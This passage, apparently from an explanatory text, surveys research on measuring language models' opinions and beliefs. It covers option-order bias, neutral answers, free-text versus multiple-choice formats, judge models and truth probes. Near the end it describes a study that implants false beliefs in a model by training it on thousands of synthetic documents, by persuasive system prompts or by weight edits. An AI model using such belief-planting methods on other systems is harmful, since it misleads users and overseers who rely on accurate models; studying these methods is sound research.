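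Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, suggests that people's confidence changes with the situation. On this view, Juliet would be sure of equality in a debate and less sure in front of her class. Schwitzgebel objects that she could undervalue a black student's essay about equality while agreeing with its conclusion. A researcher could test this by asking her to bet on the conclusion while she is marking. If she bets as confidently as she does in a debate, a shift in confidence doesn't explain her marks.

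Other philosophers think beliefs come in fragments. In 1982 David Lewis wrote that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had used different parts of this inconsistent picture on different occasions. Andy Egan later developed the idea, and Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe people's information in terms of the tasks they can use it for. Someone may immediately agree that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but be unable to think of an English word that ends that way, so her knowledge is available for the closed question but not the open one.

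On this account, Juliet uses one fragment in arguments and another for quick judgements. If so, asking her to defend equality just before she marks might make her marking fairer, because it would bring the first fragment into use. If it made no difference, her problem would look less like one of access. Elga and Rayo's approach also avoids simply saying that she believes both things, a position Schwitzgebel finds confusing without an explanation of how each belief shows itself.

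Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between believing and not believing. For him, a belief is a cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways, and Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. If someone asks whether it is stable, the owner should say when it crashes rather than just yes or no. A short answer about Juliet can still be reasonable in context. A debating partner might say she believes in equality, and a black student warning a friend about her class might say she doesn't.

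Two researchers could agree about every mark, argument and bet Juliet makes and still disagree about whether to call her state belief. More data wouldn't settle this, and Schwitzgebel accepts that the choice depends partly on what we want to use the word for. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* he prefers a definition that includes behaviour, partly because it encourages people to examine how they live as well as what they say. Someone studying how people reason might sensibly reserve "belief" for considered judgements. A university that wants to know whether Juliet marks fairly can check her marks without deciding what counts as belief.

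## What does a list of options do to a language model's answer?

A language model may assign the highest probability to one option but choose another in its written answer. Its answer can also change when a researcher swaps the options or lets it reply "it depends". People's answers shift in similar ways, but some of the shifts are much larger in models. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a model's choice, which is clear when a person ticks a box.

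### How to read a choice

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Before writing each one, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can use these token probabilities to read a choice before the model has written anything. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the usual steps:

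1. The researcher gives the model the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:".
2. She looks up the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token.
3. She ignores every other token and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.12 and "B" 0.04 as the first word of its reply, with the other 0.84 going to words such as "Sure" and "As". Rescaling the two options' probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. The researcher would report that the model favours A by three to one, although its reply would probably begin with neither letter.

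She could instead ask the question many times, have the model write a letter each time, and count how often it writes each one. Models normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities, so the counts show how strongly a model leans toward each option. Some researchers make the model always write its most probable token, which gives more repeatable answers but makes a probability of 0.51 look the same as one of 0.99.

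Finally, a researcher could let the model answer at length and then code the reply. She would face the usual problems of coding, and would also have to decide how to count replies that choose no option. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) splits such a reply equally among the options. If a model is asked a yes-or-no question 100 times, says yes 60 times and declines to answer 40 times, this rule reports 80% yes. Leaving out the 40 replies would give 100% yes. Neither figure shows how often the model declined.

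In older models, the most probable first letter often didn't match the written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six models using 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys. They differed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time in the largest. Part of the gap came from refusals, since the smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions. The instructions also had an effect. When they included a sample question followed by "Answer: C", the most probable first letter in the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the sample. The written answers were spread more evenly.

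*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions. But where the two agreed, they were about equally stable.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison so far, with eight methods of getting answers from ten open-weight models and 32 million answers in total. The models had to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. Each question came in four formats, with or without option letters and in the original or reverse order. Among the larger models, the first-token method gave answers that agreed poorly across formats, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa rose to 0.74 when the model could write only a listed option, and to 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own reply. In the smallest models, no method exceeded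 0.34.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to predict someone's vote. They caution that their results may not carry over to other uses, and stating an opinion is a different task from predicting someone else's vote. Written answers also depend on how the researcher obtains them. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that results on the World Values Survey changed significantly when models reasoned before answering, and when they picked tokens at random rather than always taking the most probable one.

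### Letters and positions

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a city should spend more on buses or on parks. The model gives buses a probability of 0.70 when they are listed first and 0.40 when they are listed second. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for buses, and position moves the probability by 0.15 in either direction. Testing only the first order would suggest a strong preference for buses, while testing only the second would suggest a preference for parks.

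A bias towards the first option could come from its position or from its letter, A. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Chujie Zheng and colleagues that separated the two. Moving the letters to different positions made little difference, but removing them greatly reduced the bias in GPT-3.5. Researchers can't apply one correction to all models, because models favour different letters. On a test where every letter was equally likely to be right, LLaMA-30B chose A most often (34.6% of the time), while GPT-3.5 chose C most often (32.3%).

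The order of the options usually has only a small effect on people's answers, but *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing an answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Models' biases also aren't just stronger versions of human ones. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), the order of the options strongly affected two Llama 2 models, but acquiescence was slight in the smaller model and reversed in the larger one.

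A single figure for bias can hide how often the order matters. Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions with two options, once in each order:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the same option both times | 60 questions | 84 questions |
| Chooses A both times, so its option changes | 28 questions | 16 questions |
| Chooses B both times, so its option changes | 12 questions | 0 questions |
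| Share of all answers that are A | 58% | 58% |

Models X and Y both choose option A 58% of the time, but reordering the options changes X's answer on 40 of 100 questions and Y's on only 16. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that a common measure of bias is the product of how often answers change with the order and how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. This is 0.40 × 0.20 for X and 0.16 × 0.50 for Y, so both score 0.08.

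Across 41 open-weight models and 12 tests with right answers, less accurate models changed their answers far more often (a rank correlation of −0.95). Changes were also concentrated on questions where the model's top two options were almost equally probable.

Ok and colleagues then compared two remedies. The first estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. This spread the changing answers more evenly across the letters but hardly reduced the number of changes. The second asks each question in both orders and multiplies each option's two probabilities. This removed about a third of the changes, partly by making models choose the same wrong option every time. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the share of questions that a model consistently got wrong rose by 6.2 points. An answer that stays the same when the options are reordered is therefore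 more reliable, but it may not be more valid.

Tests with right answers can also make a model look less sensitive to option order than it would be on opinion questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with four hosted models, position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models get almost everything right, so reordering the options can change few answers. Opinion questions have no accuracy ceiling, and many offer options that are about equally good.

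### What remains after averaging

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income, and averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Before averaging, every model favoured the letter A. After averaging, base models, which are trained only to predict text, spread their answers almost evenly over the options on every question. The answers of models further trained to follow instructions varied more, but they weren't generally closer to the American population's. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

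An even split is a reasonable answer to some of these questions, since a language model has no sex or health insurance. But the result casts doubt on earlier claims about whose opinions models share. Suppose a model always splits 50–50, while young people split 55–45 on an issue and older people split 80–20. The model will seem to share young people's views, although it has given no sign of having a view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, where models looked most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided.

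Averaging over the two orders can also create an even split. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two defensible options, mostly about work and values. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order. Because swapping the order changed which option was B, the model chose each option exactly half the time, as an indifferent model would. Won and colleagues call this "position lock".

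They detect it by checking whether a model gives mostly the same letter in both orders. The table shows six of the nine models. The middle column is the average share of answers that went to whichever option the model chose more often, so 50% would be an even split on every dilemma:

| Model | Share for the favoured option | Dilemmas with the same main letter in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 0 of 18 |
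| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 3 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 1 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 11 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53% | 18 of 18 |

A model that picked letters at random would have the same main letter in both orders on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Opus and DeepSeek are clearly above this, but Sonnet's result could be chance. The two columns are closely related because a locked dilemma always averages out to roughly an even split.

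GPT-5.5's answers are far from random even after averaging. This shows that near-random answers are not a general feature of language models, though it doesn't directly contradict the 2023 results, which came from census questions and token probabilities. Didenko and colleagues also found stable differences between models. They gave 20 models choices between two legitimate courses of action and varied the topic, the role the model had to play, the language and the randomness of its answers. Scores shifted by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order.

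Won and colleagues' results also depended on how they accessed the model. They first used Opus through Anthropic's command-line program, then sent the same questions directly to the company's servers. The share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% to 39%, and the favoured option's share rose from 67% to 83%. Allowing Opus to reason reduced the locked share further, to 22%. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the drop involves only three dilemmas and Opus reasoned on only 18% of the questions. DeepSeek's locked share fell much more when reasoning was allowed, from 100% to 22%.

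*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues instead that models choose the same letter in both orders to express indifference when they have no neutral option. Its evidence is that treating such cases as 50–50 makes a model's other choices easier to predict, and that order effects become rarer in larger models. But the better fit doesn't distinguish indifference from position lock, because 50–50 would also be the best prediction for a model that ignores the options, as long as their order is random.

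A researcher could distinguish an indifferent model from one locked onto a letter by gradually improving one of the options. The indifferent model should soon choose the improved option in both orders, while the locked one would keep giving the same letter. Token probabilities, where available, can also show a preference that isn't visible in the letters. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.99 when B is parks and 0.80 when B is buses. Its most probable letter is B both times, which looks like an even split. But parks got 0.99 and 0.20 in the two orders, while buses got 0.01 and 0.80. Multiplying each pair gives 0.198 for parks and 0.008 for buses, so the model strongly favours parks once its preference for B cancels out. Companies that host models rarely provide these probabilities, so researchers who study the most capable models usually have only the letters.

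### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Some models refuse to choose. When Won and colleagues sent their questions directly to Anthropic's servers, Opus refused to pick a letter 10.3% of the time, sometimes explaining that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. It never refused when they used the command-line program. Adding general instructions for an AI agent to the direct questions also eliminated the refusals, so a model's willingness to choose can depend on instructions that the researcher didn't write. The software that read the answers took a letter from any reply that contained one, so it wrongly counted Haiku's statement that it could not reduce the choice "to A or B" as a choice.

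Offering a neutral option gives a model a clearer way to decline. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how this affects the gap between the values that models endorse and the choices they make. They asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, such as privacy or truthfulness, for every pair from a list of 16. These answers gave each model's stated preferences. The models also chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Mahajan and colleagues call these revealed preferences, although the dilemmas are imaginary and the model still only gives an answer. (In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by contrast, a model has to carry out the task it chooses. Several models still showed large position biases.)

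Each set of answers produced a ranking of the 16 values. The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed:

| Where models could answer "equal" or "it depends" | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in questions about stated values | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

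When models could answer neutrally, they did so on between 48% and 100% of the questions about stated values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers before ranking the values, which helps explain both changes in the correlation.

Suppose a model consistently puts safety above creativity but treats privacy and respect as equal. If it has to choose between privacy and respect, it may pick one arbitrarily, and many such picks will distort its ranking. When it can answer "equal", those picks disappear and the ranking depends on its firmer preferences. These match its choices in the dilemmas better, even though the model hasn't changed. The correlation of 0.7 therefore describes only the pairs that a model was willing to rank.

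Excluding neutral answers also causes trouble in the dilemmas. If a model gives neutral answers to 98% of them, only 60 of the 3,000 remain to rank 16 values, and those 60 may be unusual. A correlation near zero could then result from too little information rather than from a conflict between the model's words and choices. A model that answered "it depends" to every question of both kinds would be consistent, but it would have no rankings to compare. Keeping the neutral answers as ties wouldn't solve this, because too many values would share the same rank. Reporting how often a model declines to choose in each setting, and then how often its remaining answers agree, would be more informative.

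The decision to allow neutral answers also affects comparisons between models. Among 16 models with a score on a general index of capability, more capable models had better-matched values when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). There was no clear relationship when both sets of questions allowed them or when neither did. Whether a researcher concludes that values become more coherent as models improve could therefore depend on where she allows neutral answers.

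Models may choose the neutral answers partly because of their letters. In all five wordings of the question about stated values, "equal" was option C and "it depends" was option D. A model that tends to choose the last option would therefore look thoughtful about conflicts between values. Researchers could check this by moving the neutral answers to A and B for a random half of the questions and seeing whether models still choose them as often.

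Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. This made a few models more consistent but many less consistent, including all the Claude models, so forgetting the ranking probably doesn't explain the gap. A model may have trouble applying 16 ranked values to a situation that involves several of them, or the ranking may have described its priorities poorly.

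## Do language models express the same opinions in free text?

Language models sometimes take one side of a political issue when they pick from a list and the opposite side when they write freely. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed in multiple choice but disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing in multiple choice to agreeing in free text on any statement.

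Röttger and colleagues ran these tests in January 2024, and both models are far behind today's, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would reverse. The design is still worth understanding, because researchers designing later studies face the same choices.

For the free-text version, the researchers wrote ten prompts that asked for an opinion in a blog post, an opinion piece, a podcast and so on. Each prompt also told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing", so the model had to take a side with or without the list. This makes it easier to attribute the reversals to the change from the list to a writing task, but it doesn't show what a model would write if it weren't told to take a side.

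Another of their experiments suggests that models often don't take a side unless they are told to choose. When the researchers showed ten models the four options without an instruction to choose, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of these invalid answers and found that 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals to answer.

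The reversals all went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. If the models' opinions were just unstable, some should have gone the other way. Either acquiescence in multiple choice or a habit of disagreeing in essays would produce this pattern. The researchers coded 200 free-text answers by hand, and 79% disagreed with the statement. Testing negated versions of the statements, as Hill and Roberts did with people, would show whether a model rejects both a statement and its opposite.

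Röttger and colleagues also report that the models' free text was generally more right-wing and libertarian than their forced-choice answers. This may be a result of the same habit. Both models started out on the libertarian left, so they had probably agreed with more left-wing statements than right-wing ones. If they disagreed in free text with the statements they had agreed with before, they would seem to move right without any change in their politics.

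Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers on 23 statements across the ten multiple-choice prompts and on 13 across the ten free-text prompts. Mistral contradicted itself on 14 and 10. Wording is unlikely to explain the reversals between formats, though, because the researchers compared the majority answer over all ten prompts in each format, and random variation wouldn't always push that majority the same way.

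### How a judge model codes an answer

Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, decide what position a text expresses. The judge gets the question, the text and a list of categories, and returns one category. Its instructions affect how it classifies a text. For example, Ahnert and colleagues asked the judge whether a statement expressed a preference for "exactly one" of the survey's answers, so a text expressing equal preference for two answers would count as having no preference.

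Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort each text into "agree", "disagree" or "neither". Its labels matched the hand coding for 99% of Mistral's texts and all of GPT-3.5's. But the texts were easy to classify, because both models had been told to take a clear stance and only 5% of the hand-coded texts were "neither".

Scoring free text is harder when the judge has to recognise degrees of support. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which a government limits a right, such as by requiring three months of national service. GPT-4.1 then scored the models' paragraphs from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). To check its scoring, two graduate students scored 100 paragraphs. The students gave the same score to only 56 (a kappa of 0.43), but were within one point on 95. GPT-4.1 matched one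 student on 80 paragraphs and the other on 62.

The judge therefore agreed with each student better than the students agreed with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a human coder, but its scores are still imprecise. A paragraph that calls a policy "acceptable if temporary" could be a 3 or a 4, and adding more judges won't settle which score is right unless the coding scheme has a rule for such cases.

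A judge can also be cautious in the sense of signal detection theory. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used three judge models to classify what other models had written about authoritarian statements. Because a single judge might have a cultural slant, the study used a Western, a Middle Eastern and a Chinese model, and counted a text as authoritarian only if all three classified it that way. This rule caught only 38% of the texts that human coders had labelled authoritarian, and flagged 3% of the others.

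The researchers applied the same correction that works for human coders, subtracting 3 percentage points from the share of texts flagged and dividing by 0.35. If the judges flag 10% of a model's texts, the corrected share is 20%, and if they flag 25%, it is 63%. Each extra percentage point flagged adds almost three to the corrected share, so the correction magnifies errors. If the judges caught only 30% of authoritarian texts, the 63% should have been 81%. For the Russian model GigaChat, the corrected share was 79%, with a margin of error from 52% to 100%. The correction also assumes that the judges are equally accurate on every model's texts. They may miss more from a model that hints at its views than from one that states them bluntly, which would make the subtler model look less authoritarian.

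### What newer studies find

Samway and colleagues also had models rate the scenarios directly by choosing a number from 1 to 5. For 20 scenarios in English, they compared both kinds of answer with the ratings of four people. The table shows how far six of the eleven models were above or below the human average, with the difference between the formats in the last column:

| Model | Choosing a number | Writing a paragraph | Change |
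|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 | +0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +0.14 | +0.62 | +0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.04 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.34 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Across all eleven models, scores changed by about 0.3 points on average, but increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Writing a paragraph made Llama 4 Maverick more willing to accept limits on rights and Claude Sonnet 4 less willing. A judge that scored every paragraph too high, or every paragraph too low, couldn't produce changes in both directions. The format also changed how the models compared, with Llama and Claude 0.1 points apart when they chose numbers and almost 1.5 points apart when they wrote.

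Samway and colleagues emphasise that no model differed significantly from the human raters when it chose a number, whereas nine did when they wrote paragraphs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mistral Medium 3 was further above the humans in its numbers (0.39 points, not statistically significant) than in its paragraphs (0.28 points, significant). The four human raters also disagreed a lot, with average ratings from 2.1 to 3.6, and they only chose numbers, so nobody knows how the judge would have scored paragraphs written by them.

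The ranking of models also changed with the answer format in a study of gender stereotypes. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models 360 short passages, each followed by a question. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. Half of the passages contained the answer. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models when it chose from a list and the least biased when it answered in free text.

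Much of this change occurred because models more often declined to name anyone when they wrote freely. The multiple-choice version also let them decline, with an answer such as "undetermined", so permission to decline can't explain the difference. Perhaps the models treated that version as an exam question in which one of the people must be the answer. The judge also put refusals, noncommittal replies and the occasional irrelevant one in the same category as a correct "the passage doesn't say", so a model could get a lower bias score in free text without relying less on stereotypes.

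Merzlyakova and colleagues also used 158 opinion questions about gender from American surveys. Here, two of the three models were about as far from American public opinion in free text as in multiple choice. Their answers may have stayed the same, but they could also have moved from one side of public opinion to the other and ended up equally far from it.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoided judges because they consider judges' labels too prone to error. They studied eight open-weight models in three steps:

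1. Each model filled in two standard questionnaires about ten values, such as security, power and pleasure. This gave two rankings of its values.
2. The researchers took 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five prepared replies, and calculated how probable the model found each reply. Earlier work with 681 people had shown which values many of the replies expressed.
3. They ranked the values again by the average probability of the replies that expressed them.

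The two questionnaires gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on replies correlated at only about 0.3 with either questionnaire's ranking. Questionnaires for personality traits showed a similar gap.

Random error could explain part of this. Song and colleagues found that replies expressing the same value didn't get similar probabilities, so the ranking based on replies may be unreliable. If its reliability were only 0.3, the standard correction would raise the correlation from 0.31 to about 0.66. But the replies might be inconsistent because the model has no general values for them to reveal. The two methods are related in people, whose questionnaire answers helped to predict which replies they identified with.

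This method is also closer to a multiple-choice question with hidden options than to free text, because the model doesn't write its own reply. To check that the prepared replies were plausible, the researchers mixed each set of five with ten that the model had written. The most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth out of the fifteen. This suggests that the best reply in each set was plausible, but it is weaker evidence about the other four.

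### Dropping the answers that take no side

A model's free text often takes no side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports how six models wrote about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. For 77 of the issues, most of the texts GPT wrote from a neutral prompt were neutral or ambivalent. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tested models in multi-stage role-plays, also found them noncommittal on many topics.

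Researchers who want a single score for political leaning may drop texts that take no side. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about a carbon tax, of which 10 support it, 2 oppose it and 88 do neither. Dropping the 88 gives the model a score of 83% in favour. Another model that writes 83 texts in favour and 17 against gets the same score, although its readers usually see an argument for the tax and the first model's readers usually see a balanced account.

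Splitting the neutral texts equally between the two sides would hide them, just as splitting refusals does in multiple choice. It is better to report the share of texts on each side and the share that are neutral, and to separate refusals from texts that weigh both sides, since a reader learns something only from the balanced texts.

A text is also weak evidence of a model's opinion when the prompt demands a side. In the Swedish study, when the prompt asked for a text in favour of a proposal or against it, most of the texts took the requested side on at least 97% of the proposals. This shows that a model can follow instructions, but almost nothing about which side it would otherwise favour. Röttger and colleagues used a less extreme prompt, which demanded a side without specifying which. But if a model would normally weigh both sides, its choice may still depend on something trivial, such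 as whether the prompt mentions a blog or a podcast.

### Evidence for consistency

By contrast, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found models relatively consistent between multiple choice and free text. They tested GPT-4o and several open-weight models with 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Several differences between the studies help to explain the more favourable result.

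The two studies covered different topics. Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving, while the Political Compass Test is mostly about contested issues. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, so the two results partly agree.

The two studies also used different measures. Röttger and colleagues counted reversals, whereas Moore and colleagues calculated the average distance between answers, which is 0 when the answers are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely from one side to the other. If a model switched completely on 19 of 62 questions and gave identical answers to the rest, its average distance would be about 0.14. Because that is less than a third of the maximum, the model could reasonably be called fairly consistent, although it would not be consistent on any of those 19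 questions.

The form of the questions may matter as well. A question such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" doesn't assert a claim, as a statement to agree with does, so it may produce less acquiescence. Moore and colleagues also tested some larger and newer models than GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, as researchers eventually did with children's drawings of the Earth, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

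Two details make the evidence for consistency somewhat weaker. Moore and colleagues report that large models were at least as consistent as people, but their human participants answered only reworded and related questions and wrote no free text. They also used Llama 3 to judge every model's texts, including Llama 3's own. If a judge reads into an unclear text the view it would itself choose from a list, its own answers will seem more consistent than they are.

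### Is free text more realistic?

People usually ask a chatbot for things like advice or a draft letter, and rarely ask it to rate its agreement with a statement. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in settings that resemble real use. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a related case for collecting free text in studies that use models to simulate the public. They argue that free text can reveal views the researcher didn't anticipate and is less likely to steer the model towards the researcher's categories. Only 11 out of 53 such studies collected any free text.

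Einwiller and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether free text predicts realistic behaviour. They measured how often 17 models expressed authoritarian views in four ways. The models rated statements from psychological questionnaires, discussed the same statements in their own words, chose what to do in short scenarios, and carried out 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues, such as drafting a policy statement. For 14 of the models, the researchers then checked how well each of the other measures predicted results on the writing tasks:

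| Measure | Correlation with realistic writing tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rating statements | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Choosing actions in scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |
| Discussing statements | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |

This favours free text, but only weakly, because the margins of error overlap so much that the real difference could be small. The scenarios, which were also multiple choice, did nearly as well, so a concrete situation may help as much as an open answer. Even the best measure greatly exaggerated how often authoritarian views appear. The corrected shares for discussing statements ran from 15% to 79%, while those for the writing tasks never exceeded 8%. Someone could use the discussions to guess which models are more authoritarian, but not to estimate how much authoritarian text users will see.

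The opinions models express in free text also depend on how the question is worded. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics, using both multiple choice and free text. It changed only the politically loaded words in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The models tended to move towards the side that uses the term.

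Loaded premises had an even larger effect, especially in free text. A question about immigration might mention pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in the other. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a helpful answer addresses the user's concern. But it also suggests that removing the answer options does not remove the researcher's influence. The wording of the question may matter more without a list of options, because it is then the only guide to what the answer should be about.

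The variation in models' free-text opinions has limits. In *PoliticsBench*, the models' broad political tendencies stayed fairly stable through the stages of a role-play, with an average maximum variance of 3.63 on a 20-point scale. Schuman likewise rejected the idea that pollsters can get any answer they like from people.

The argument from realism is convincing for questions about what users will read. If a newspaper wants to know whether a chatbot slants its readers' letters about rent control, it should collect the kinds of requests its readers make, have the chatbot write the letters, and code them for slant; a questionnaire is a poor substitute. But the result may not hold for other kinds of requests, and a prompt that demands a blog post with a clear stance may differ from the readers' requests as much as a questionnaire does.

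The same argument doesn't show that free text reveals the model's true opinion. An answer can be typical of what users see and still depend on the user's choice of words. To support a claim that a model holds an opinion, a researcher would need to find the same position across formats, wordings and tasks, including tasks in which the model isn't asked for an opinion. Some positions might pass this test, since even GPT-3.5 didn't reverse its position on most of the statements.

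Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that the right test format depends on how people will use the model. For example, a company that has a model sort job applications into "interview" and "reject" gives it a forced choice every time. To find out whether the model treats women fairly in that job, the company should test it with the same two options, even if the model supports equality when it writes essays.

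## Which answers show what a language model takes to be true?

Factual questions have right answers, so a model's replies to them are easier to score than its opinions. But the score doesn't show what the model takes to be true. The model may reach a right answer by picking the option that looks different from the others, or give a wrong one because it is playing a character.

Some critics doubt that language models take anything to be true. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured leaving more descendants rather than having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things.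 Likewise, a model might predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better if it keeps track of which claims are true.

This shows only that models could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none, and propose four requirements for finding out whether they do.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

The requirements apply to something inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs, partly because bets like those Graham offered people don't work on a model that can't collect the prize. But researchers can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only these numbers. A common kind calculates:

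probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe multiplies each activation in the list h by its learned weight in the list w and adds up the results (w·h). It classifies a statement as true if w·h + b is above zero, where b is a constant.

The first requirement is that the representation be accurate about things the model ought to know, such as that Paris is in France. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because in any collection of settled facts, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to check online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did very well on statements like "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance.

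Coherence requires the representation to treat rewordings of a claim alike and to be logically consistent. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gives "even" a probability of 0.7 should give "odd" 0.3. Coherence alone doesn't show what the model takes to be true, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could also pass the test.

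Uniformity means the same probe should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise, nobody could use it to find out what a model believes about a new subject. The evidence is discouraging, because Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where truth corresponded to different directions in the activations for positive and negative statements, even when both were about cities.

The last requirement, use, is that the model should rely on the representation when it answers. Suppose a researcher changes the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they resemble those for a false statement. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation to give advice. A representation can meet each of the four requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

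### Training a model on a falsehood

With most beliefs, researchers don't know what the model should have learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by choosing the falsehood themselves and trying to make a model believe it. Their most successful method had three steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim was true.
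2. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
3. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They compared this with two other methods. In one, they stated the falsehood in a persuasive system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the other, they directly edited the part of the network that seemed to store the original fact.

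The 24 false claims came in four grades of plausibility. The table summarises how the models trained on documents did:

| Grade | Example | Used the claim in tasks | Kept it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent event the model couldn't know about (5 claims) | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Usually | Usually |
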